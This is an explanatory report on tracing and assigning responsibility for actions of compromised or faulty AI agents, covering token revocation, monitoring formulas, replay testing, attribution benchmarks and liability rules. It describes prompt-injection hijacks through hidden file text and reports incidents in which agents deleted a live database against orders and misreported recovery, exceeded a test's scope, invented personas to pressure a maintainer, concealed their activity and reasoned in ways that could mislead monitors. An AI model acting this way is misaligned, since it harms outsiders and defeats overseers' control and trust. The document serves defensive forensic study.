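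Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, argues that the central problem was that each organisation checked Drift's tokens on its own, with no shared system for passing on a revocation. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software. The argument fits the email tokens and API keys well, but the Salesforce tokens less well, because Salesloft and Salesforce revoked those for every customer at once. Detecting the theft of the Salesforce tokens took longer than revoking them.

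Checking network addresses might have shortened that delay. Drift's genuine requests came from a published set of addresses, while the attacker's came from elsewhere, including the anonymising network Tor. If Salesforce accounts had accepted Drift's tokens only from the published addresses, the attacker's requests would have failed. Sender binding might not have helped as much, because an attacker inside Drift's cloud could probably have stolen the private keys along with the tokens. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker also failed in that case.

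### Restricting the other agents in the chain

Even if someone revokes a compromised agent's token promptly, other agents may already be acting on its instructions. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, proposed a way to restrict them in November. (ZTA stands for "zero trust architecture", in which a system checks every request, wherever it comes from.) Separate monitoring software reports whether each agent is normal, degraded or compromised. An enforcement point then calculates what an agent may do now:

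```
E = D ∩ C ∩ K
```

D is everything the agent received through delegation. C is what the current mode of the agent's branch allows. A branch is one route through the delegation chain, and its mode is normal, restricted or "jail". K is what the company's policy allows, given the reported condition of this agent and any relevant agents above it. Since E can't contain anything outside D, a report can reduce or restore an agent's authority but can't extend it beyond the original grant.

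Khan and Syed work through an example in which the last of three agents may read and write. With the agents from the earlier chain, and a policy under which the orchestrator's condition matters for writing but not for reading, the results are:

| Report | What the translation agent may do |
|---|---|
| All agents are normal | Read and write |
| The orchestrator is degraded | Read |
| The report on the orchestrator is missing or too old | Read |
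| The translation agent has read untrusted input, and its branch is in jail mode | Only what the jail policy lists, which excludes writing |
| An agent outside this chain is degraded | Read and write |

Restrictions can also pass up the chain. If the translation agent has read malicious text, the enforcement point reassesses what the reading agent may do on this task, but not on unrelated ones. This could limit attacks in which one agent misleads another, which credential checks alone would miss because the second agent's credentials remain valid.

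Khan and Syed report no experiments. The five properties they set out for the design follow fairly directly from the formula and their assumptions, so they show that the rules are consistent but not that the rules would stop real attacks. Khan and Syed also acknowledge that an ordinary policy engine could make the same decisions given the same information. The design also depends on prompt reports, so in the Drift case it could have done nothing until somebody discovered the theft.

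False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 2% of healthy agents during a task, the errors are independent, and every agent's condition matters. A false alarm would then affect about 6% of tasks with three agents (1 − 0.98³) and 18% of tasks with ten. A company can reduce this by making each action depend on fewer agents' conditions, but it may then miss a real compromise. A failure of the monitoring system would also stop every action that requires a current report, even if no agent has done anything wrong.

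An attacker could cause false alarms on purpose, for example by sending a healthy agent text that looks like an attack, so that the enforcement point restricts that agent's branch. Khan and Syed didn't measure how often any of this would happen, which depends on whether the monitoring software can tell a compromised agent from one that is merely faulty.

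## Whether logs can tell a bug from a breach or normal behaviour

An investigator who reads the logs afterwards also has to tell a compromised agent from a faulty one, which can be hard even if nobody has falsified an entry. There are three separate questions to answer:

- Which agent caused the outcome, and at which step?
- Did the agent have permission to do what it did?
- Why did it do it?

A signed trace helps identify the agent and the step, and a token shows what the agent was able to do. Neither records why the agent acted as it did, which an investigator needs to know to tell a bug from a breach. If the reading agent misread a column in the sales file, Ana's company can correct the agent's instructions. If the agent followed hidden text instructing it to report a false total, the company has to find out who planted the text and which other agents have read it.

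Nian and colleagues say a defensible audit should establish the action, its context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and how well the record resists tampering. Their list doesn't include the agent's reason for acting. The verdict on compliance can be "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". A case may be undecidable because the log keeps only the last of several attempts. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and a person approves a reworded version. If the log contains only the second email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working around the policy.

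### One log entry, five explanations

Suppose the customer database at Ana's company has this entry:

```
02:00:14   export   customers.csv   48,210 rows
agent: reading-agent    user: ana@example.com    result: allowed
```

At least five explanations fit.

| Explanation | What led to the export | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal request | Ana scheduled an overnight copy of the customer list | Her signed request, or the settings of the schedule |
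| Model error | Ana asked for sales by customer, and the agent fetched the whole list unnecessarily | Nothing the agent read asks for an export, and it sometimes makes the same mistake on clean input |
| Hijack | Hidden lines in the sales file told the agent to export the list | The lines are in the agent's context, and it stops exporting when they are gone |
| Stolen key | Someone used the agent's key and token from another computer | The request came from an unfamiliar address, and the agent's own trace has no such call |
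| Permission set too wide | The agent inherited access to the list, although its task needed one file | The token covers the customer list |

The hour of an export proves little, because agents work at any time and companies often schedule large exports for the night. An overly broad permission can accompany any of the other explanations, whether error, hijack or theft, because it allows the export but doesn't cause it.

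### Narrowing down the cause

An investigator can test these explanations in a fixed order, starting with the cheapest check.

| Step | Evidence it needs | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify the agent's identity and the delegation chain | Signatures, public keys, network addresses and the database's own record | A mismatch suggests a forged record or a stolen credential. A match shows only that someone with the agent's key made the call |
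| 2. Compare the action with the delegated scope | The token, the policy in force at the time and the exact arguments of the call | An action outside the scope means that enforcement failed. An action inside it may still be one that the user never wanted |
| 3. Trace the instruction to its source | Everything the agent read, including files as they were at the time, messages, tool results and saved memory | Text that asks for the action is a suspect. If there is none, a model error is more likely, unless the record is incomplete |
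| 4. Replay the run without the suspect text | The saved context, the same version of the model, its settings and simulated tools | If the action stops, the text probably contributed to it |
| 5. Repeat the replay with and without the text | Enough runs to measure how often the action occurs in each case | A clear difference between the two rates rules out chance |

In Ana's case, suppose the signatures are valid, the request came from the company's own servers, and the reading agent's trace contains the same call. A stolen key is then unlikely, though an attacker who had taken over the agent's machine could produce the same evidence. The investigator then finds that the reading agent was using the orchestrator's token for Ana's whole account, which is why the database allowed the export. Ana hadn't scheduled anything, and the saved copy of the sales file contains a hidden request for the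 customer list.

Even so, the agent might have ignored those lines and exported the list for some other reason. To check, the investigator replays the run 20 times with the hidden lines and 20 times without them. If the agent exports the list in 14 of the runs with the lines and none without them, the lines almost certainly influenced the export. If they had no effect, all 14 exports would fall in the group with the lines in only about one in 600,000 such experiments.

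The company could use the same procedure to explain a wrong total in Ben's summary. If the total is wrong about as often after someone removes the hidden lines, the agent is probably misreading the file because of a bug. The hidden lines are still evidence that somebody tried to hijack the agent.

### How far a replay can be trusted

A single replay is weak evidence because language models usually give different answers to the same input. If the hidden lines work 30% of the time, one replay with the lines in place has a 70% chance of not reproducing the export. Even twenty replays can miss a rare fault. If an agent exports the list by mistake in one run out of ten, there is a 12% chance that 20 replays without the lines will not show the mistake (0.9^20).

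A successful attack is harder to reconstruct by replay when the model resists most attacks. In Gray Swan's public competition, injections succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model. At that rate, an investigator would need about 600 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

Any change to a model's input can change its output, so the investigator should also try replacing the suspect lines with harmless text of the same length. The investigator has to simulate the tools, or each replay would export the customer list again. If the provider has withdrawn the model or changed it without notice, the replay tests a different system from the one that acted.

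A replay can show that a piece of text caused an action, but it can't show that anyone meant it to. A colleague might have written "send the full customer list to the agency" in the sales file as a note to another person. The agent would behave the same way as in a hijack, so the investigator would have to ask the colleague what the note was for. An agent that an attacker built is also hard to replay, because the attacker may refuse to supply a copy or supply one that behaves well.

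### What failure-attribution benchmarks measure

Researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, the part of this work that identifies which agent caused a failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents were trying to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three experts labelled the failures by hand, each taking 23 to 31 hours. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those through discussion.

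Who&When looks for the decisive error. Let τ be the whole run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

```
Z(τ) = 1   and   Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0
```

In other words, the run failed, but it would have succeeded if this agent had acted correctly at this step. When several mistakes meet the definition, the earliest one gets the label.

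The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for identifying the right agent and 14.2% for identifying the right step. For the benchmark's only hand-built system, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

The scores are low partly because the logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems and includes every agent's inputs and configuration, plus a working copy of the system for replays.

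| Benchmark and evidence | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, without the correct answer to the task | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| TraceElephant, full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| The same, without the correct answer to the task | 60.6% | 27.6% |

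Recording what the agents read helped much more than replaying the runs, and an investigator can't recover those inputs later if nobody saved them. The rows without the correct answer are closer to a real investigation, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also points out, because a company would normally use agents to find a total it didn't already know. Chen and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well score higher.

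The correct label isn't always obvious either. Suppose the reading agent reports a false total, and the mailing agent is supposed to check it against the file but doesn't. The reading agent would be at fault under Who&When, because its mistake came first. The mailing agent would be at fault under TraceElephant, because the task could still have succeeded until it skipped the check. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) merges the views of several annotators instead of settling on a single verdict, and also scores a model's explanation of each faulty step.

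These benchmarks have a more basic limitation for an investigator who suspects a breach. If the reading agent reports a false total, the label is "reading agent, step 2" whether the agent misread a column or obeyed a hidden instruction, so even perfect accuracy would not distinguish the two. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) comes closer to the problem by examining whether a trace separates the origin of a fault from its later effects, such as the first visible deviation and the final failure. When the sales file contains the hidden lines, the fault originates there, but the first visible deviation may be a strange sentence in the summary, and the failure is Ben's wrong figure. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that a failure may appear in an agent three steps away from its cause, and that attackers can leave misleading evidence in between.

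Methods built for attacks don't seem to work well on ordinary mistakes, or vice versa. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) took tools designed to trace poisoned data and applied them to ordinary failures in multi-agent systems, where they did poorly. The paper's explanation is that an attacker's text has to push the model in a particular direction, which leaves a pattern that a reasoning slip doesn't. Conversely, the prompt that Laws and colleagues adapted from Who&When missed many attackers that their own prompt caught. An investigator who doesn't yet know whether there was an attack therefore can't be sure which kind of tool to use.

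### Why a test needs runs without an attacker

A company also needs to know how often a detector accuses a healthy agent. This is the false-alarm rate:

```
false-alarm rate = runs without an attacker that the detector flags
                   ÷ all runs without an attacker
```

A false-alarm rate is the share of attack-free runs that a program flags, so a test in which every run has an attacker can't measure it. A program that flagged everything would catch 100% of the attackers in such a test. For this reason, the auditor that Laws and colleagues built has no known false-alarm rate. Failure-attribution benchmarks have a similar gap. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as starting from a run that produced a wrong answer, so the benchmarks don't test whether a method can recognise a run in which nothing went wrong.

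A better test would mix attacked, faulty and healthy runs, and measure how often a detector confuses each kind with the others. Some of the faulty runs should end the same way as the attacked ones, for example with the same wrong total, so that the detector can't rely on the outcome alone.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) is probably the closest published test of whether logs can tell a bug from a breach or normal behaviour. It uses 303 agent runs, 162 unsafe and 141 safe. The agents work with files, a browser and a chat in which simulated colleagues sometimes press them to do something unsafe. Some of the harm comes from malicious requests and some from careless work on harmless tasks. Including both is better than testing only attacks, but both are labelled "unsafe", so a detector can score well without telling them apart. The dataset also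 leaves out runs in which an agent attempted an unsafe action but didn't complete it, and real logs will contain many of those.

The final test set has 68 safe runs, too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. A detector that raised no false alarms on any of them could still raise false alarms on about 4% of safe runs in general. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 safe runs without a false alarm.

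### When most alarms are false

A rate of a few percent sounds tolerable, but compromised runs are probably rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is compromised, and a detector catches 98% of these but also flags 5% of the others. In 100,000 runs:

- 100 are compromised, and the detector flags 98 of them.
- 99,900 are not, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

Only 98 of the 5,093 alarms are right, which is about 2%. In general, if b is the share of runs that are compromised, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

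```
r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))
```

Better recall hardly helps here. Even if a detector caught every compromised run, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

A company can also make alarms more reliable by using the detector only when something already looks wrong, which is how Laws and colleagues expect people to use their auditor. If one in ten of the runs that users report is compromised, about 69% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. But the other nine runs would mostly be real failures, which resemble attacks more than healthy runs do, so the false-alarm rate would probably be above 5%. An auditor that has to name a culprit every time has a false-alarm rate of 100% on uncompromised runs, so its verdict is no evidence that an attack took place.

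Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an idea of how rare serious incidents can be. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for cases in which Claude had got into outside systems without authorisation. An initial scan passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. These aren't false alarms in the sense used above, because the scan looked for signs of internet access, not misconduct. Claude found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 24 million transcripts.

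The search also shows that a log review can miss a case if the relevant logs are left out. Anthropic had earlier scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic hadn't realised belonged in the search.

### Replit's deleted database

Logs can also show what looks like sabotage when no outsider has compromised the agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent when, he reported, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to act without permission. The agent then wrongly said that the data couldn't be restored.

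The agent and the step were easy to identify in this case, but whether the action was permitted is harder to establish. Although Lemkin had forbidden any change, the agent's credentials allowed it to delete the live database, so checking the token would have found nothing wrong. An auditor could show a violation only if the record also contained Lemkin's instruction. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. This reduces what the agent can do, whatever the reason for its mistake.

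Lemkin published messages in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned no data. The agent generated this explanation afterwards, when asked for one, and it may have little to do with the cause. Investigators could test it by replaying the session to the same point, giving the agent normal query results, and counting how often it still deleted the database.

### The AISI incident

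The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious case a year later. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor on 28 July 2026. From the network log alone, this could easily have been an intruder. Staff soon found that an AI agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and stopped all tests within an hour of the alert.

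The agents had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. AISI found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

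No outsider had hijacked the agents, and they hadn't escaped from their test environment. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It hadn't told them not to use the internet in other ways or not to deceive people, because it hadn't thought this necessary. The agents could therefore do far more than AISI meant them to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the actions unsanctioned because they went beyond the intended scope of the evaluation. But an enforcement point can't check actions against an intended scope that nobody has written down.

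A configuration error was part of the cause. In some runs, a faulty prompt made going outside the task look to the agent like the only way to solve the challenge. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since agents sometimes did the same when they had the instructions they needed.

An agent left public messages on GitHub with advice for other agents working on the challenge, and later agents found them and used the accounts it had set up. In the logs of a later run, this would look very much like prompt injection, because an agent read text from the open internet and then took an action the text suggested. But another agent in the same test wrote the text, and no attacker controlled that agent. Messages like these would complicate any attempt to trace instructions to their source.

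### Testing the agent's stated reason

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as simulated characters who were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation with a replay. Long runs like this one rely on the model's own summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, or asked it directly whether the attack was within the rules.

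The model continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 new facts in the summary, and even though with about four it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. If it had attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, the facts should have stopped it. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The direct order evidently had far more effect than the facts that the model's explanation depended on.

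The model's arguments were poor as well. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect the model was reasoning towards whichever conclusion let it finish the task. They also warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, by making a harmful action look acceptable.

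This replay is also limited because its tools were simulated and the models sometimes noticed. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it suspected a simulation too often. The evidence about the models' reasons comes from what they wrote, which nobody can verify directly.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated security challenges, again with no attacker involved. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. If an agent running on Mythos 5 attacks somebody during a task of this kind, the attack alone is therefore weak evidence of a hijack. The same log entry from an agent running on Opus 5.5 would be stronger evidence, but it is hard to say how much stronger, because the newer Claude models often recognised the challenges as tests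 of their behaviour and may act differently in ordinary use.

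## Who answers for a compromised agent's action

Suppose an investigator establishes that Ana's reading agent emailed the customer list to an outsider because of hidden lines in the sales file. The agent can't compensate the customers or change its own permissions, so a person or company has to, and the logs don't determine which one. Whoever planted the lines is most to blame, but Ana's company may never identify that person.

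Suppose also that Ana's company buys the orchestrator from a provider, which hires the reading agent from a smaller supplier. Five parties could then have to answer for the leak:

| Party | In Ana's case | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| The user who asked | Ana | Her request, and any approvals she gave |
| The organisation that set the permissions | Ana's company | What the orchestrator's first token covered |
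| The agent's provider | The company that sells the orchestrator | Whether the orchestrator narrows the token at a handoff, and which supplier it uses |
| The sub-agent's owner | The supplier | The reading agent's model, instructions and servers |
| The service that accepted the call | The mail service | Which permissions it offers, and what it checks and records |

*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, points out that a system can stay within its authority and still do harm because somebody defined that authority badly. An investigator who looks only for the agent that acted would miss the person who defined the authority.

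### Passing liability along the chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that liability, the duty to pay for a loss, should follow the contracts between adjacent parties in the chain. If the leak costs Ana's company 100,000 dollars, the company claims that sum from the orchestrator's provider. The provider has to pay even if the supplier was at fault, and can then try to recover the money under its own contract with the supplier.

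Checking the work follows the same route. The supplier gives the provider signed evidence that the reading agent did its part. Ana's company then checks the provider's work and whether the provider properly checked the supplier's.

Recovery depends on what the next contract allows and whether the next party can pay. If the supplier's contract caps its liability at 10,000 dollars, the provider bears the other 90,000. That seems fair, since the provider chose the supplier and accepted the cap. Outsiders, such as the customers on the leaked list, have no contract with the provider or the supplier, so they would need another legal basis for a claim against either.

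In a long chain, Ana can't reasonably audit a sub-agent several handoffs away. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" and suggest *liability firebreaks*, which are points fixed in advance by contract. An agent that reaches one must do one of two things:

1. Accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain.
2. Stop and ask the human for a new grant of authority.

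They want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an external email.

An agent has no money, so the first option works only if the company behind the agent has agreed to pay. An enforcement point should apply the firebreak rather than leave the choice to the agent's model, because a hijacked orchestrator could accept unlimited liability on its provider's behalf and carry on.

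The second option depends on Ana reading what she approves. In its August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that frequent approval requests train people to click "allow" without thinking. It added that such approvals undermine the accountability they are supposed to provide.

Tomašev and colleagues call the resulting danger a "moral crumple zone", Elish's (2019) term for a person who has little real control but is in the chain to absorb the blame. Ana's approval should probably count against her only if she could see what would happen and had a realistic chance to refuse.

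They also suggest that whoever takes on a task should deposit money before starting. The client can challenge the result within a set period by depositing a matching sum, and a panel settles disputes that software can't. This scheme suits visible failures better than thefts, which may come to light much later, as the Drift theft did. If the client discovers the harm after the challenge period, the agent's reputation score falls, but the proposal doesn't necessarily require anyone to pay.

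### Placing liability on whoever could best prevent the loss

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, start from a different dispute, over whether a platform may block an agent that a user has authorised to operate her account. They acknowledge that their economic model doesn't yield a single liability rule. But they think it supports a principle, which is that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. They divide it up as follows:

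- The agent's provider answers for actions outside the agent's scope, privacy breaches the agent causes, and missing logs.
- The platform answers for negligent authentication or interface security, and for blocking certified agents arbitrarily.
- The account holder answers for knowingly authorising a malicious agent, misusing a sound one, or overriding required warnings.
- An independent certifier answers for grossly negligent or corrupt reviews.

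The list doesn't include a sub-agent's owner or an employer that sets its staff's permissions, so applying the principle to Ana means extending it.

The two approaches are partly compatible. Contracts can specify whom Ana's company claims from first, before anyone has worked out who was careless. The provider and the supplier can then use the prevention principle to decide who bears the final cost.

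### Two versions of Ana's leak

**Overly broad permissions.** The hijacked reading agent holds the token for Ana's whole account and emails out the customer list. Under the contract rule, Ana's company claims from the provider, which then claims from the supplier whose agent sent the list. The supplier can reply that its agent needed only one file and should never have been given access to more. The supplier could perhaps have used a model that resists injection better, but no supplier can rule out hijacking.

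Ana's company and the orchestrator's provider could both have prevented the leak more reliably. The company gave the orchestrator access to the whole account, and the orchestrator passed that access on unchanged. If the provider's product had no way to narrow a token, the provider should probably bear most of the loss. If it had one and the company switched it off, the company should.

Zhang and Xu's list doesn't settle this, because "outside the agent's scope" could mean outside what the token allowed or outside what Ana requested. The token allowed the export, but Ana had asked only for a summary. A written task specification, like the one Muruaga's gateway checks, would give both sides a text to cite. Ana did none of the things on the list. The mail service also bears little responsibility, unless the only permission it offered was access to the whole mailbox.

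**A breached supplier.** This time the reading agent's token covers only the sales file, but attackers break into the supplier's servers, copy the file and make the agent return a false total. The customer list is safe because the token doesn't cover it, so narrow permissions limit both the damage and everyone's possible liability.

If only the party best able to prevent the breach is liable, the supplier must pay, because it was best placed to secure its own servers. Under the contract rule, the provider pays Ana's company and then recovers the money from the supplier. If the supplier goes bankrupt, Ana's company gets nothing under the first rule, whereas under the contract rule the provider has already paid it and is left with the loss. The contract rule therefore gives the provider a stronger reason to check its suppliers' security or require them to carry insurance.

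The party best placed to prevent losses can also change during an incident. If the supplier discovers the breach on Monday but doesn't tell the provider until Thursday, the supplier has a weak defence for losses in between. From Thursday, the provider can revoke the token, so it has a harder time blaming the supplier for further losses. Ana's company may also bear some of the cost if it could easily have removed the commissions tab before sharing the file.

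### When everyone has a small share

A common objection is that a long chain leaves each party with such a small share of the loss that nobody has enough reason to prevent it. A company that looks only at its own costs will take a precaution if

```
its share of the loss × reduction in expected loss > cost of the precaution
```

Suppose tighter permissions would cost $2,000 a year and reduce the expected annual loss from leaks by $6,000. A company that bore the whole loss would gain $4,000 by paying for them. If five parties shared the loss equally, each would save only $1,200, so none would spend the $2,000, even though the precaution is worthwhile for the group.

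Zhang and Xu find a similar problem in their model, where an agent's provider spends too little on safety when some of the harm falls on the platform or on other people. Competition can make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues expect some agents to skip expensive checks to offer lower prices, and they want checks to be mandatory for tasks such as financial transactions.

The contract rule partly answers the objection because each party passes the full claim to the next, rather than splitting the loss equally, until it reaches someone who can't pass it on. But parties still end up with small shares of the loss when contracts cap liability or the evidence is inconclusive. For example, if an altered message leaves a blame set of two agents, their owners might split the loss even though one of them did nothing wrong.

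A firebreak makes one party responsible for the whole loss, which restores that party's reason to act. But Tomašev and colleagues describe this liability as "non-transitive". If that means the provider can't recover from a careless supplier, the supplier has less reason to be careful. A better arrangement would let Ana's company claim the whole loss from the provider and let the provider keep its right to recover from the supplier. The provider would presumably charge more for taking on that risk.

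### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST doesn't currently require a record of the delegation chain. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent so that nobody can secretly alter the record, and how to connect each action to a human's authorisation. It proposed a project that would link agents to users, actions to agents, and decisions to the prompts and data behind them. The project would record more than the final action, but the proposal doesn't specify a record of every handoff.

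The first phase also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which are among the hardest to hold anyone accountable for. Its planned result is a non-binding practice guide. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses to the paper. The project page from NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and lists a draft project description as a future step. In September, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, but their purpose is to keep tokens away from attackers.

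Other US guidance focuses on the individual agent. Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommends giving every agent a distinct identity and narrow permissions. It also warns that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments and still look legitimate in the audit logs.

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Ana's sales summary wouldn't normally qualify. Article 12 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. This covers more than the final action, but the article doesn't mention delegation. It specifies what the logs must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their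 faces or other physical features.

Providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the reading agent's logs are on the supplier's servers, this duty doesn't require Ana's company to obtain them. Article 25 may help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. A provider could use that agreement to obtain a sub-agent's records.

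None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Bucci and Lu go further than NIST or the EU. They want designers to make it possible to reconstruct the whole chain of delegations and identify who made each one. But their document is an unfinished draft from an industry group, and nobody has to follow it.

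### Logs that reveal too much

A record detailed enough to assign responsibility can leak data. To find the hidden lines in Ana's sales file, an investigator needs a copy of what the reading agent read, including the commissions. In a Verified Execution Trace, every later agent also receives the earlier agents' results. NIST's August post adds that logs often contain unprotected credentials.

Zhang and Xu would require certified agents to keep reliable logs and to limit the data they access and retain. The logs would include authorisations, times, confirmations and unusual outcomes, but their list does not include the full text an agent read. Such a log could show that the reading agent had permission to open the sales file, but not that the file contained an attack.

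Companies may also want to hide the chain itself. The orchestrator's provider might not want Ana's company to know which supplier it uses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the provider monitor the supplier and send Ana's company a signed summary instead of the raw logs. The company then has to trust the provider's monitoring, and an attacker who controls the provider's systems could sign a false summary.

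They also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the data. Such a proof could show that the approved program processed the sales file, but not that the file was free of hidden instructions, because a program can run as designed on a poisoned file.

A reasonable compromise is to put only hashes in the shared trace and have each company keep the corresponding text encrypted. An investigator could decrypt the text after an incident and use the hashes to check whether anyone had changed it. Short entries need a secret random value added before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash every plausible commission until one matched. The company could later delete the text without breaking the hash chain, but investigators could then no longer search it for hidden instructions or replay the run.
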